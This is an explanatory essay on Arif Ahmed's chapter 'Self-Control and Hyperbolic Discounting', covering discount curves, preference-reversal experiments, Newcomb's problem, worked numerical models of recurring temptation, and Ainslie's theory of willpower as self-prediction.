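# Arif Ahmed's "Self-Control and Hyperbolic Discounting": evidential decision theory and resisting temptation

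## Hyperbolic discounting, preference reversal and the two decision theories

Arif Ahmed's *Self-Control and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2018) is an essay on whether it can be rational to resist temptation. It is the fourth chapter of *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality*, a collection that José Luis Bermúdez edited for Cambridge University Press. Ahmed argues that someone who expects to meet the same temptation many times can have a reason to resist it today, because resisting today is evidence that they will resist later. Such evidence is a reason for acting under evidential decision theory but not under causal decision theory, so the two theories can disagree about everyday choices, such as whether to eat a second slice of cake.

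The claims credited here to Ahmed's chapter come from Richard Pettigrew's review of *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality*. The worked examples of temptation are reconstructions, and their numbers are not Ahmed's.

### The standard case

Bermúdez asked all the contributors to think about one kind of situation. As Bermúdez, in the introduction to *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality*, describes it, a person resolves at a time t1 to pursue a large benefit that will arrive at t3. At t2, somewhere in between, a smaller benefit becomes available, and taking it means losing the large one. Psychologists call the two options the smaller-sooner reward and the larger-later reward. At t1 the person prefers the larger-later reward. By t2 the preference has flipped, for the time being, and the person must either hold out or give in. (Bermúdez also lets the person pay at t1 to remove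 the temptation in advance, a device that belongs with the rival accounts of self-control.)

Johanna Thoma, another contributor, gives an everyday version, which Pettigrew retells. Before a coffee break, you would rather watch one episode of a television programme than none, but would rather watch none than two, because you have work to finish. When the first episode ends, you prefer two to one. An episode's length later, you return to your original ranking.

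Self-control is puzzling because it seems either unnecessary or irrational. Bermúdez takes the case of a designated driver who declines a drink. If the wish to stay sober is stronger, the driver is doing what he or she most wants, and it is hard to see what self-control adds. If the wish for the drink is stronger, declining it goes against the driver's preferences at the moment of choice, which are the only ones that standard decision theory takes into account. An earlier resolution therefore has no weight of its own. Ahmed's proposal is attractive partly because he looks for a reason to resist in what the tempted person wants now.

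### Two ways of discounting the future

Why would a preference flip just because time has passed? The usual answer appeals to a discount function, a rule giving the present value of a reward according to how long one must wait for it. Two such rules matter here, and van Baal, Walasek and colleagues, in *Impulsivity and self-control as timeless concepts*, trace them to the economist Paul Samuelson (1937) and the psychologist James Mazur (1987) respectively. For a reward of size A at a delay of D, with k setting how steeply the person discounts, they are:

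Exponential: V = A × e^(−kD)

Hyperbolic: V = A / (1 + kD)

An exponential discounter takes the same proportion off a reward's value for every extra day of waiting. A hyperbolic discounter takes off a large proportion for the first days of delay and very little for later ones. In Bermúdez's example, someone may prefer $10 today to $11 tomorrow but be happy to wait from day 100 to day 101 for the extra dollar. A hyperbolic discounter can have both preferences, but an exponential discounter who prefers $10 today must also prefer $10 on day 100 to $11 on day 101.

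Suppose a person who discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per day is choosing between 30 units of some good on a given day and 100 units three days later. Ten days ahead, the smaller reward is worth 30/11, or 2.73, and the larger one 100/14, or 7.14, so the person prefers the larger. On the day itself, the smaller reward is worth its full 30, while the larger is still three days off and worth 100/4, or 25, so the person now prefers to give in. The preference switches when 30/(1 + d) equals 100/(4 + d), where d is the number of days left before the smaller reward. This gives d = 2/7, or about seven hours.

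| Time before the smaller reward | Hyperbolic (k = 1): 30 units | Hyperbolic: 100 units | Exponential (k = 0.2): 30 units | Exponential: 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 2.73 | 7.14 | 4.06 | 7.43 |
| 1 day | 15.00 | 20.00 | 24.56 | 44.93 |
| About 7 hours | 23.33 | 23.33 | 28.33 | 51.83 |
| None | 30.00 | 25.00 | 30.00 | 54.88 |

The exponential discounter in the last two columns never switches, and a line of algebra shows why. Divide the value of the larger reward by the value of the smaller:

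(100 × e^(−k(d + 3))) / (30 × e^(−kd)) = (100/30) × e^(−3k)

The d cancels out, so only the fixed three-day gap between the rewards matters. With k = 0.2, the larger reward is worth 1.83 times the smaller from any distance. With k above roughly 0.4, the person is very impatient but steady, and prefers the smaller reward from any distance. For the hyperbolic discounter, the same ratio is (100/30) × (1 + d)/(4 + d), which shrinks as the day approaches and falls below one in the last seven hours.

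This result assumes that one value of k applies to both rewards. Pettigrew summarises a chapter in the same collection by the psychologists Leonard Green and Joel Myerson, who point out that people discount large rewards less steeply than small ones, and in that case even exponential curves can cross. If k is 0.5 for the 30 units and 0.45 for the 100, the larger reward is ahead ten days before the smaller one is due (0.29 against 0.20) but behind on the day itself (25.9 against 30). So hyperbolic discounting isn't the only way to produce a preference reversal, which is a switch from preferring the larger-later reward to preferring the smaller-sooner one, caused only by the passage of time.

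A person who acts on a preference reversal lacks dynamic consistency, which means choosing later what one earlier planned to choose, when one has learned nothing relevant in between. Many women who opposed anaesthesia before childbirth changed their minds in labour, and researchers have often cited this as a case of hyperbolic discounting. But nearly all who changed their minds were first-time mothers, who may well have learned something about the pain, so they may not have been dynamically inconsistent. Because the definition concerns choices, someone whose preferences reverse but who sticks to the plan is still dynamically consistent.

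### How often preferences reverse

Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012) make the point about first-time mothers in *Four days later in Cincinnati*, where they doubt that the evidence for hyperbolic discounting is as good as its reputation. Most of that evidence comes from asking people two questions on the same day. In one such experiment, by Keren and Roelofsma, the larger reward always came four weeks after the smaller one. The smaller reward was preferred by 82 per cent of people when they could have it at once, but by only 37 per cent when it was 26 weeks away.

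A preference reversal is a change in preference over one pair of rewards between two dates. It does not follow from preferring the smaller, sooner reward in a near pair and the larger, later reward in a distant pair, when both pairs are judged on the same date. Read and colleagues imagine a boy who wants to buy his girlfriend a present for her birthday in three weeks. He sensibly prefers $100 now to $110 in four weeks, and $110 in 30 weeks to $100 in 26. After 26 weeks he has no reason to change his mind, since the birthday is long past. Similarly, someone who doubts that he will be paid later may take cash today over a larger post-dated cheque, and still pick the larger of two post-dated cheques.

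Testing for real reversals requires asking the same people more than once. In their first experiment, the researchers had 128 participants choose on four successive Tuesdays between sums such as £20 within a day and £21 in a week. Each week they drew one participant in fifteen and paid out one of that person's choices. They compared each choice made in advance with the same choice made when the smaller sum was due, and counted 86 changes of mind, 44 towards the smaller-sooner reward and 42 towards the larger-later one.

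The second experiment ruled out some ways of explaining away this result. 201 Americans chose between a $20 gift certificate in three weeks and a $21 one in five. Three weeks later, without warning, they could choose again, now between $20 within the hour and $21 in two weeks. There were 19 shifts towards the smaller, sooner reward and 20 towards the larger, later one. If hyperbolic discounting were driving people's choices, there should have been far more shifts towards the smaller reward than towards the larger one.

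Earlier studies of this type had produced conflicting results. Among patients in a substance abuse programme, 26 of 30 shifts were impatient, compared with 29 of 95 among MBA students. When Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen offered people fruit or junk food a week ahead and then again at the moment of eating, 70 of the 75 changes of mind were towards junk food. Read and colleagues suspect that group pressure influenced the results of the first two studies and appetite those of the third.

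The kind of reward does seem to matter a great deal. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, in *Working Over Time*, also followed people over time, and found very little inconsistency in choices about money but considerably more in choices about tedious work. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, pooled 86 studies that use a simplified model, in which any delay multiplies a reward's value by a factor β, on top of ordinary exponential discounting. A β of 1 means no extra preference for immediate rewards. They estimate β at 0.938 for money and 0.750 for other rewards.

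Even the figure for money is hard to reconcile with the gift certificate results. A β of 0.938 reduces £21 to £19.70, so anyone with that β should take £20 on the day, however patient they were beforehand. Yet people kept to 240 of the 303 advance choices to wait in the two experiments. The average may combine a minority with a strong bias and a majority with almost none. That would fit Halevy's finding in *Time Consistency* (2015) that at least half of his subjects were consistent over time. Part of the hyperbolic pattern may also have nothing to do with time. In *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2023), Enke, Graeber and Oprea obtained nearly the same curve from tasks that required similar arithmetic but no waiting, and they attributed it to mistakes people make when a valuation is difficult.

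Ahmed's argument, as Pettigrew reports it, starts from a person who at a single moment would like to give in now and to resist on every later occasion. The same-day studies are evidence that people have this combination of preferences, and it also appeared among the Tuesday participants. In the first week, 47 per cent of them took the smaller sum when it was immediate, against 38 or 39 per cent for the later pairs. The longitudinal results bear on whether such a person needs the argument. Someone whose preferences will not reverse when the later occasions arrive will resist then anyway, and needs no encouraging sign today. The argument is therefore most useful where reversals are common, and present evidence suggests they are more common with snacks and dull work than with gift certificates.

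### Self-control without discounting

Another criticism is that self-control shouldn't be understood in terms of discounting at all. Van Baal and colleagues define a self-control conflict as one between deliberation and temptation, in which a person has a view about what would be best but wants something else. The tempting thing usually comes sooner, but it needn't. They change the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait for two, so that the immediate reward is an apple. A child who thinks it best to eat the apple, and does so instead of waiting for two marshmallows, shows self-control by taking the smaller-sooner reward. In their other example, a habitual penny-pincher has resolved to enjoy a dinner with a friend but can't help ordering the cheapest wine, which is a lapse of self-control even though the choice favours the future.

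Loewenstein and Carbone (2024), in *Self-control ≠ temporal discounting*, argue along similar lines that self-control problems come from emotions and bodily states conflicting with deliberation. Read and colleagues had already illustrated this idea. Someone in an odourless room might choose fruit over bacon when both are ready, then switch to bacon if they smell it frying, even if they are told it will now take longer. In ordinary life the smell and the short wait nearly always come together, so it is easy to mistake the effect of the smell for an effect of the short wait.

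These examples make a persuasive case against treating a discount rate as a measure of willpower. They weaken Ahmed's argument less, because it depends on a temptation that is strong when present and weak in prospect. Hyperbolic discounting produces that pattern, but so does a sensory cue such as the smell of bacon. The penny-pincher could also use the argument, provided there will be other dinners.

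### Newcomb's problem

The argument also depends on a disagreement between the two decision theories. On both theories, a person should multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. Ahmed's short book *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021) gives the example of a bettor who is 75 per cent confident in one horse and 25 per cent confident in another. If a win is worth 8 on the first and 10 on the second, and a loss is worth nothing, the bets are worth 6 and 2.5, so the first is better. Nobody disputes this, because placing a bet neither affects the race nor reveals anything about it.

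The theories give different verdicts when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Isaacs and Levinstein describe in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A highly reliable predictor has already guessed what you will do, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone.

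Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the theory that one should choose the act one would be most pleased to learn one will perform. Ahmed, who defends it, puts it as an instruction: "Do what you most want to learn that you will do." Say the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice people make. Then, treating dollars as the measure of value:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

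Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

An evidential reasoner takes one box, because learning that you will take one box would be much better news than learning that you will take both. They would do the same with any predictor that is more than 50.05 per cent accurate.

According to causal decision theory (CDT), one should choose the act expected to cause the best results. The million is already in the box or not, and nothing anyone does now can change that. If the probability that it is there is p, taking one box has an expected value of p × $1,000,000, and taking both has an expected value $1,000 higher, whatever p is. A causal reasoner can agree that people who take one box usually leave richer, but will reply that they were going to find the million there in any case and have passed up $1,000.

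A recurring temptation has the same structure as Newcomb's problem if today's choice is a sign of later choices but doesn't influence them. Giving in today is then like taking the extra $1,000, and resisting in the future is like the million in the opaque box.

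## Ahmed's argument that an evidential reasoner can resist temptation

Ahmed's argument begins with someone who has watched one episode and is now tempted to watch another. According to Pettigrew, Ahmed adds to the standard case the assumption that this person knows they will face the same choice many more times, perhaps in every coffee break until they retire. The argument has four steps.

1. The person would rather give in this time, but would also rather resist next time and every time after that, because people feel this kind of temptation only when the choice is in front of them.
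2. If resisting today made it likely enough that they would resist in future, they would prefer to resist today.
3. Resisting today is unlikely to have so large an effect. But it is likely to be evidence that they will resist next time.
4. Under CDT only the effects of resisting count, so the person should give in. Under EDT the evidence counts too, so the person may well have reason to resist.

The first step includes no prediction about what the person will want at the next coffee break, when they will presumably feel tempted again. Under the third step, today's choice can affect later ones, but not enough to make up for what the person gives up by resisting. The conclusion is cautious because EDT's verdict depends on how strong the evidence is and how much the later occasions matter to the person today.

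### A worked model

A reconstruction with numbers shows how strong the evidence has to be. Take the hyperbolic discounter from the earlier example, who has k = 1 per day and is choosing between 30 units now and 100 units in three days. The larger reward is worth 25 to them at present, so resisting costs 5. Now let the same choice come back every ten days. Seen from today, resisting on the nth later occasion is better than yielding on it by this amount:

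100/(4 + 10n) − 30/(1 + 10n)

For the next five occasions this gives 4.42, 2.74, 1.97, 1.54 and 1.26, which add up to 11.9. Suppose, to begin with, that the person will either resist on all five or yield on all five. There are then four ways things could go, with these present values:

| | Resist on the next five occasions | Yield on the next five occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Resist today | 43.4 | 31.4 |
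| Yield today | 48.4 | 36.4 |

Yielding today is better by 5 in either column, but someone who resists every time gets 43.4, compared with 36.4 for someone who yields every time.

An evidential reasoner gives the columns different weights depending on today's choice. Say the person thinks they are 80 per cent likely to resist later if they resist today, but only 30 per cent likely if they yield today. Then:

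Resist today: 0.8 × 43.4 + 0.2 × 31.4 = 41.0

Yield today: 0.3 × 48.4 + 0.7 × 36.4 = 40.0

So the person should resist, by a small margin. The result depends on the gap between the two probabilities, which is 0.5 here. This gap is the evidential shift: the probability of resisting later given that one resists now, minus its probability given that one yields now. Under EDT the person should resist if

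evidential shift × value of later resistance > 5

With five later occasions, the shift has to be more than 5/11.9, or about 0.42. With ten, later resistance is worth 16.2, so the shift has to be more than about 0.31. The same rule holds if the person might resist on some later occasions and yield on others, as long as today's choice shifts the probability of resisting by the same amount on each later occasion.

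A causal reasoner gives the columns the same weights whatever they do today, because CDT, as Isaacs and Levinstein describe it, holds fixed whatever is outside the agent's control. If today's choice has no influence on later ones, the probability of resisting later is some number u in both cases:

Resist today: u × 43.4 + (1 − u) × 31.4

Yield today: u × 48.4 + (1 − u) × 36.4

The later occasions add the same amount to both lines, and the second line is higher by 5 for every value of u, so the person should yield.

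If today's choice has some influence on later choices, a causal reasoner can count that influence. Suppose resisting today would strengthen a habit and so raise the probability of resisting later by 0.1, while the other 0.4 of the shift was only evidential. With five later occasions, the habit adds 1.2 to the value of resisting, well short of 5. Both reasoners face the same threshold of 0.42, but the causal reasoner has to reach it through causal influence alone.

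The threshold falls as the series gets longer:

| Later occasions, ten days apart | Present value of resisting on all of them | Evidential shift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | Impossible to reach |
| 2 | 7.2 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 11.9 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 16.2 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 31.7 | 0.16 |
| 1,461 (forty years) | 50.4 | 0.10 |

Someone with only one more occasion ahead should yield even if today's choice is a perfect sign of the next, because resisting next time is worth only 4.4, less than the 5 gained by yielding today. In this model the argument is also much stronger for a daily coffee break than for an occasional one. If the temptation returned every day, resisting on the next ten occasions would be worth 56.2, more than resisting every ten days for forty years, and a shift of 0.09 in the probability of resisting later would be enough to justify resisting today.

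### Why the shape of the discount curve matters

The argument needs someone who wants to yield now and resist later. An exponential discounter with a single discount rate never wants both, because they rank the two rewards the same way from any distance. With k = 0.5, for example, the larger reward is worth 22.3 when the smaller one is available, so this person prefers to take the smaller reward of 30 units today and on every later occasion. Resisting now would be evidence that they will resist in future, which they would consider bad news, so under EDT they would have a further reason to yield now.

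Even a preference reversal may not be enough to make resisting rational under EDT. The person in the earlier example, who discounts the small reward exponentially at 0.5 and the large one at 0.45, also reverses their preference. Yielding today is worth 4.1 more to them than resisting. But they discount the future so steeply that, if the choice returns every ten days, resisting on every later occasion is worth less than 0.1 to them in total. So under EDT they should yield, even if they are certain that all their later choices will match today's.

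The hyperbolic discounter differs because the discount curve flattens at long delays. In the recurring model, the value of resisting on the nth later occasion shrinks roughly as 7/n. Since the sum of 1/n over all positive whole numbers is unbounded, so is the total value of later resistance. Any fixed positive shift, however small, is therefore sufficient if there are enough later occasions.

This result is less useful in practice than it sounds, because the total grows by only about 4.9 each time the number of occasions doubles. A shift of 0.10 is enough for someone with forty years of temptations ahead, but a shift of 0.05 would require about 48,000 years. The result also requires the shift to stay fixed. If today's choice is weaker evidence about more distant occasions, so that the shift falls by a fifth from each occasion to the next, adding occasions soon stops helping. The shift for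 the next occasion would then have to exceed about 0.48, however long the series.

The argument also applies to people whose discounting doesn't follow a pure hyperbola. Suppose someone chooses between 30 units now and 35 in three days, and discounts according to the simplified model that Cheung and colleagues used, with their β of 0.75 for rewards other than money and an assumed ordinary discount rate of 1 per cent a day. Resisting now gives up 4.5 units of present value. If the choice returns every ten days for ever, all the later resistance is worth 28.1, so a shift above 0.16 is enough. The threshold can't fall any lower here, because the later values shrink fast enough to keep their sum finite. The psychiatrist George Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control*, argues that the pure curve explains self-control better than the simplified one,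 partly because its long tail gives people more to gain from their own later cooperation.

### Which way to run the argument

Pettigrew points out that if EDT and CDT disagree about temptation, one can either assume that rationality requires people to resist temptation and infer that EDT is right, or assume EDT and infer that rationality requires people to resist. He leaves open which of these arguments Ahmed prefers.

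Arguing from temptation to EDT is more ambitious, since it would give a reason to reject CDT that doesn't depend on Newcomb's problem. The argument assumes that giving in would be irrational and that the evidential shift makes it so. A defender of CDT can deny that giving in is irrational. They already say that people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem are rational, although such people usually end up poorer, and they can say the same about people who take the second episode. It may be good to be the sort of person who resists, even if resisting on a given afternoon isn't rational.

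They can also find support among people who have no stake in the dispute between EDT and CDT. In another chapter of Bermúdez's collection, Gold (2021) argues that either resisting or succumbing can be rational as a means to what one wants, depending on the unit of agency one identifies with, such as the self of the moment or the person over time. On Gold's view, one needs a different kind of reason to show that people ought to resist.

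Alternatively, a defender of CDT can agree that resisting is rational but explain why differently. Resisting may strengthen a habit more than Ahmed supposes, in which case CDT also favours resisting, or an earlier resolution to resist may itself be a reason to do so.

The common belief that one should resist temptation supports EDT only for temptations that recur, and only when the evidence is strong enough. With five occasions to come, an evidential reasoner should yield if the evidential shift is 0.40 and resist if it is 0.45, but most people who think it rational to resist don't think it depends on that difference. An evidential reasoner should also yield to a temptation that will never return, if their choice is no sign of anything else they care about. Bermúdez's standard case involves a single temptation, and people who think it rational to hold out there need some reason besides Ahmed's.

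Arguing from EDT to temptation is safer but will persuade fewer people. The argument assumes EDT, on whatever other grounds support it, and its conclusion is that someone whose evidential shift is above the threshold should resist. A defender of CDT can accept every step after the first, since the rest is only arithmetic once the preferences and probabilities are set, and still reject the conclusion because they reject EDT. The result is useful to people who already accept EDT, because it gives them a reason to resist that comes from their present preferences and does not require them to override those preferences with an earlier plan.

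### The chapter in Ahmed's work

Ahmed gave a talk with the chapter's title at a workshop on rationality and self-control at Texas A&M University in May 2017. Bermúdez groups the chapter with others on what causes preferences to reverse and whether a reversal is a sign of irrationality. *Rationality and Future Discounting*, which Ahmed published in the same year as the chapter, asks whether anything can justify caring less about a benefit merely because it comes later. He rules out both uncertainty about the future and the expectation of being better off by then as justifications. The argument about temptation does not depend on the answer, because EDT takes the person's present preferences as given.

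Pettigrew describes Ahmed's proposal as new, "to my knowledge", and gives it a single paragraph in a review of the whole collection. The idea that people treat a present choice as a sign of later ones is older, and Ainslie had already built a theory of willpower on it, but Ahmed's use of it to set EDT against CDT seems to be new. Other discussion of the chapter is hard to find, and critics have done little to test its argument in print. The works that cite it include two of Ahmed's own books, *Evidential Decision Theory* and the collection *Newcomb's Problem* (2018), which he edited.

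The argument fills a gap in Ahmed's earlier work. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), he argued that beliefs about causes have no special role in decision-making, largely by devising what he called "schemes for extracting money from the people who think" they do. One chapter covers realistic cases, which matter because people disagree about the original Newcomb's problem, and an everyday case where one theory was plainly wrong might settle the dispute. According to *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post about that chapter, Ahmed rejected most of the proposed examples and accepted only versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

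In a prisoner's dilemma, two people each choose to cooperate or defect, and neither can influence the other's choice. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the two are very alike, one person's cooperation is evidence that the other will cooperate too, so an evidential reasoner may cooperate where a causal reasoner defects. According to the post, neither choice is obviously wrong.

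For the person choosing today, the four outcomes in the recurring model are ranked as they are in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The best is to yield now and resist later, followed by resisting every time, then yielding every time, and finally resisting now and yielding later. Recurring temptation can therefore be seen as extending the one kind of realistic case that Ahmed had already accepted, with the person's own later choices in place of the other prisoner's. But it is a less clean example, because today's choice might well affect later ones through habit or memory, while one prisoner's choice cannot affect the other's.

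*Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* removes that complication with a thought experiment about a past choice. You have taken a pill that stops you remembering the next few minutes, and you see a transparent box with $10 in it and an opaque box. The experimenter tells you that you faced the same choice yesterday, also after taking the pill, and that the opaque box contains $1,000 only if you took it alone then. Today's choice cannot affect yesterday's, but it is good evidence about it, since the same person is choosing in the same circumstances. If the two choices are equally likely to match whichever you make today, an evidential reasoner should take the opaque box alone when the probability of a match is above 50.5 per cent. As in Ahmed's argument, the evidence comes from a person's tendency to choose alike on different days.

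Ahmed's reason for rejecting another group of realistic cases is harder to reconcile with his later argument. Suppose a gene causes both smoking and lung cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking would then seem to be evidence of cancer, so EDT would seem to forbid it, although almost everyone agrees that someone who enjoys smoking should smoke in this case. Ahmed answers with the tickle defence. The gene presumably makes people smoke by giving them an urge to smoke, and people can tell whether they have the urge. Once they know they have it, smoking gives them no further evidence about the gene, so an evidential reasoner can smoke.

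The blog post questions whether a rational person must know their own desires so well. In its version of the case, everyone with the gene has an overwhelming desire to smoke, and you don't know whether you are one of them. Managing not to smoke would then be good news about your health, so EDT would again seem to give the wrong advice.

If people can feel exactly how strong a recurring temptation is, that feeling may already tell them how they will behave at later coffee breaks, and resisting today may add little evidence. Resisting can still be evidence if they know their desires less well, but the same ignorance weakens Ahmed's reply about smoking, which depends on people knowing their desires.

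## Whether one choice is evidence about later choices

Ahmed's argument works only if resisting temptation today is good evidence of resisting it later. Ainslie has argued since the 1970s that people do treat their own choices as evidence about their later ones, and *Self-Control and Hyperbolic Discounting* cites three of his works. But Ainslie's explanation of why this evidence matters differs from Ahmed's and fits better with causal decision theory (CDT).

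### Ainslie's theory of self-prediction

According to Ainslie (2009), in *Recursive Self-Prediction in Self-Control and its Failure*, a dieter who eats one piece of chocolate loses some of the expectation of sticking to the diet, even though the chocolate causes no noticeable weight gain. He thinks willpower works because people treat the present choice as a test case for a series of similar choices, so the rewards of the whole series seem to depend on it. People who expect to keep to a diet have more to lose by breaking it, so they are more likely to keep to it, which confirms the expectation. A lapse can lower the expectation and so make further lapses more likely.

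Ainslie compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma between a person's successive selves. When two people play the game repeatedly, each has a reason to cooperate because the other can retaliate. A later self has no motive to punish an earlier one, but Ainslie explains that if it looks back on a lapse, it may decide that resisting would be wasted effort because the selves after it will probably give in too. That prospect deters lapses much as the threat of retaliation would.

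Ainslie (2007), in *Can Thought Experiments Prove Anything About the Will?*, illustrates the idea with a game for a lecture audience. He asks each person in turn to say "cooperate" or "defect". Cooperating earns everyone in the room a dime, including the person who says it, while defecting earns that person alone a dollar. The game stops at an unpredictable point after at least twenty people have played. Cooperating costs a player 90 cents, so it pays only if it leads at least ten later players to cooperate who would otherwise have defected. If most players so far have defected, one cooperator is unlikely to reverse the trend, but if most have cooperated, a single defection might end the trend. The game works better as an illustration than as an experiment, because real players cared a great deal about how they looked to the others.

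A person can avoid the damage of a lapse by treating it as an exception. An alcoholic may reason that drinking on New Year's Eve won't affect the rest of the year, but the same might then be true of birthdays, and of Saturdays. Ainslie thinks this is why abstinence is easier than moderation. Most smokers manage to quit for good, as do about half of alcoholics, but only 5 per cent of overweight dieters keep the weight off. Smoking is clearly distinct from not smoking, whereas a diet can be loosened slightly without crossing a clear line. Hunger may be a simpler explanation for the dieters. EDT may also permit drinking on New Year's Eve if that night really is unlike others, because drinking then is weak evidence about other nights.

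Ainslie also compares temptation to Newcomb's problem. In his version, the predictor is the person choosing, who knows from experience whether they usually give in. The opaque box contains expected rewards if they know they resist and is empty if they know they give in. Ainslie suggests that people feel drawn to taking only the opaque box because they are familiar with choices that both indicate a good outcome and cause it.

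But if taking one box helped to fill it, a causal reasoner would also take one box. Ainslie's version is therefore not a true Newcomb's problem, and he isn't defending EDT. *Models of preference reversals and personal rules* (Arló-Costa 2005), a commentary on his work, also examined whether the theory could solve Newcomb's problem. So writers had been discussing hyperbolic discounting, willpower and Newcomb's problem together for more than a decade before Ahmed's chapter appeared. The contrast between EDT and CDT seems to be the new part of his chapter.

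### Experiments on linked choices

Ainslie's theory contains two claims that can be tested separately. One is that people are more patient when a single choice settles a whole series, which psychologists call bundling. The other is that merely seeing a choice as a test case has a similar effect. Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested both in a 2001 study that Ahmed's chapter also cites. Students faced five weekly choices between a smaller sum of money at once and a larger sum a week later. The experimenters had used an auction procedure to find the smallest immediate sums that the students preferred to the delayed ones, so that a small change in patience would be enough to change their choices. Ainslie describes three conditions:

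- **Free:** students made each choice when it came.
- **Suggested:** students also made each choice when it came, but the experimenters told them that the present choice was "the best indication of how you will choose every time".
- **Forced:** students chose once, in the first week, for all five weeks.

Students in the forced condition chose the larger sum much more often than those in the free condition, and those in the suggested condition fell in between. The gap between the forced and free conditions was wider when Kirby and Guastello offered slices of pizza instead of money.

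Of the three conditions, the suggested one is relevant for Ahmed. In the forced condition, one choice brings about all five rewards, so a causal reasoner would count them too. In the recurring-choice model, someone who chose for five occasions at once would lose 5 today by resisting but gain 10.7 on the four later occasions, so both causal and evidential decision theory would recommend resisting. Ainslie and John Monterosso found that even rats chose a larger, later amount of sugar water more often when one choice settled three trials, which suggests that bundling works through the shape of the discount curve and needs no reasoning about oneself.

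Hofmeyr, Ainslie, Charlton and Ross (2010) later ran a similar experiment with students, half of them smokers, who made four choices two weeks apart. The smokers became more patient when they had to choose for the whole series at once, and also when they only heard the suggestion. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, covers four experiments on bundling, three of which found that it made people more patient.

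It seems that telling people their choice predicts later ones makes at least some of them more patient. This doesn't show that they were reasoning evidentially. The students may have heard the suggestion as advice. They also knew they would remember their first choice, and may have wanted to set a precedent, which is a causal reason. To separate evidential from causal reasons, an experiment would have to convince people that today's choice was a sign of later ones but could not influence them, as in the thought experiment about yesterday's boxes, where the memory-blocking pill prevents any influence. Even then, the result would only show how people choose, and a defender of CDT could say that they choose badly.

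It is also doubtful that people see their choices as test cases without prompting. The students in the free condition knew that more choices were coming but were still the least patient of the three groups. When Ainslie asked people who were trying to break a bad habit whether backsliding today would make it harder to resist tomorrow, almost as many said no as yes. Sela, Berger and Kim (2017), in *How Self-Control Shapes the Meaning of Choice*, found that people are less inclined to infer their preferences from a choice if it took self-control. If people predict their later choices in the same way, someone who resists temptation with great effort will learn less from resisting than someone who resists easily.

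Resisting today could even be a sign that one will yield tomorrow. Ainslie remarks that people who have been "good" for some time may demand less of themselves. For someone who regularly follows restraint with indulgence, resisting now is evidence against resisting next time (a negative evidential shift), which under EDT is a reason to yield now.

### Memory and causal influence

If a later self remembers today's choice and is influenced by it, today's choice helps cause later resistance, and CDT can recommend resisting too. This objection to Ahmed follows from Ainslie's theory, and Ainslie supports the causal reading with a thought experiment he credits to Monterosso. An angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that, whatever she does now, she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow. Lecture audiences agree that she then has no incentive to refuse today's cigarette, and they say the same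 if the angel tells her she will never smoke again after today. Ainslie infers that refusing seems worthwhile only because it influences later choices.

But the angel's message removes the evidence as well as the influence. Once the smoker knows what she will do from tomorrow on, today's cigarette is no longer a sign of it, so EDT also permits her to smoke. The theories would disagree if the angel instead told her that today's choice will have no effect on later ones, but that nearly everyone in her position who refuses goes on to quit, and nearly everyone who accepts does not. She should then refuse under EDT and smoke under CDT, and it is much harder to guess what an audience would say about this case.

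Ahmed's argument, as Pettigrew reports it, already allows one choice to have some causal influence on later ones. EDT and CDT still give different recommendations whenever that influence is below the threshold on its own but the rest of the evidence makes up the difference. Nobody has measured how often that happens. If Ainslie is right about people who live by strict personal rules, a single lapse may do so much damage that CDT already recommends against it, in which case such people don't need Ahmed's argument.

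*Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* mentions a more radical view, held by Huw Price. He argues that anyone who believes the contents of the opaque box depend evidentially on their choice must also believe they depend on it causally. If the same is true of a person's later choices, EDT and CDT never disagree about temptation, and Ahmed's argument can't be used to decide between them.

### Knowing one's own desires

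Ahmed uses the tickle defence to protect EDT in the smoking case, but it seems to threaten his argument about temptation. People who can feel how strong a temptation is may learn nothing more about their later choices from resisting it. No critic seems to have made this objection to Ahmed's chapter in print, so it is best treated as a test of the argument.

One could reply with another version of the defence, which Ahmed gives in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* and which *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* sets out. This version doesn't require people to know exactly what they want. Suppose you know that smoking would be worse news than not smoking, and that if you refrain, you will do so for that reason. Refraining then shows only that you are inclined to follow EDT, and that inclination has nothing to do with whether you have the gene. So smoking would not be worse news, contrary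 to the supposition.

The same reasoning has the opposite result for temptation. If you resist a second episode because resisting would be good news, you again learn that you are inclined to follow EDT, even when that means giving up something you want. But this inclination is highly relevant to your later choices, since you will have the same reason to resist at the next coffee break. If you already know your desires, an act gives you no further evidence about them, but it is still evidence about how you act on them. This also fits Ahmed's acceptance of some prisoner's dilemmas as realistic Newcomb problems, because two similar prisoners can each know what they want and still learn something about the other from their own decision.

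The reply requires people to be unsure how they will act on their desires, as most people facing temptation surely are. But this uncertainty may also reduce the shift. Bas van Fraassen suggested a version of the smoking case in which the gene affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Ahmed answers that the choice is then whether to try to smoke, and that trying is no evidence of the gene. By the same reasoning, someone whose resolve often fails is choosing whether to try to resist. Trying today may be good evidence that they will try again, but it is weaker evidence that they will succeed.

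### A long record of choices

People who have faced a temptation many times know roughly how often they resist it, so one more choice should barely change their expectations. This too is a test of the argument rather than an objection from the literature, but it may be the most serious one, because people usually know a temptation will recur from their past experience of it.

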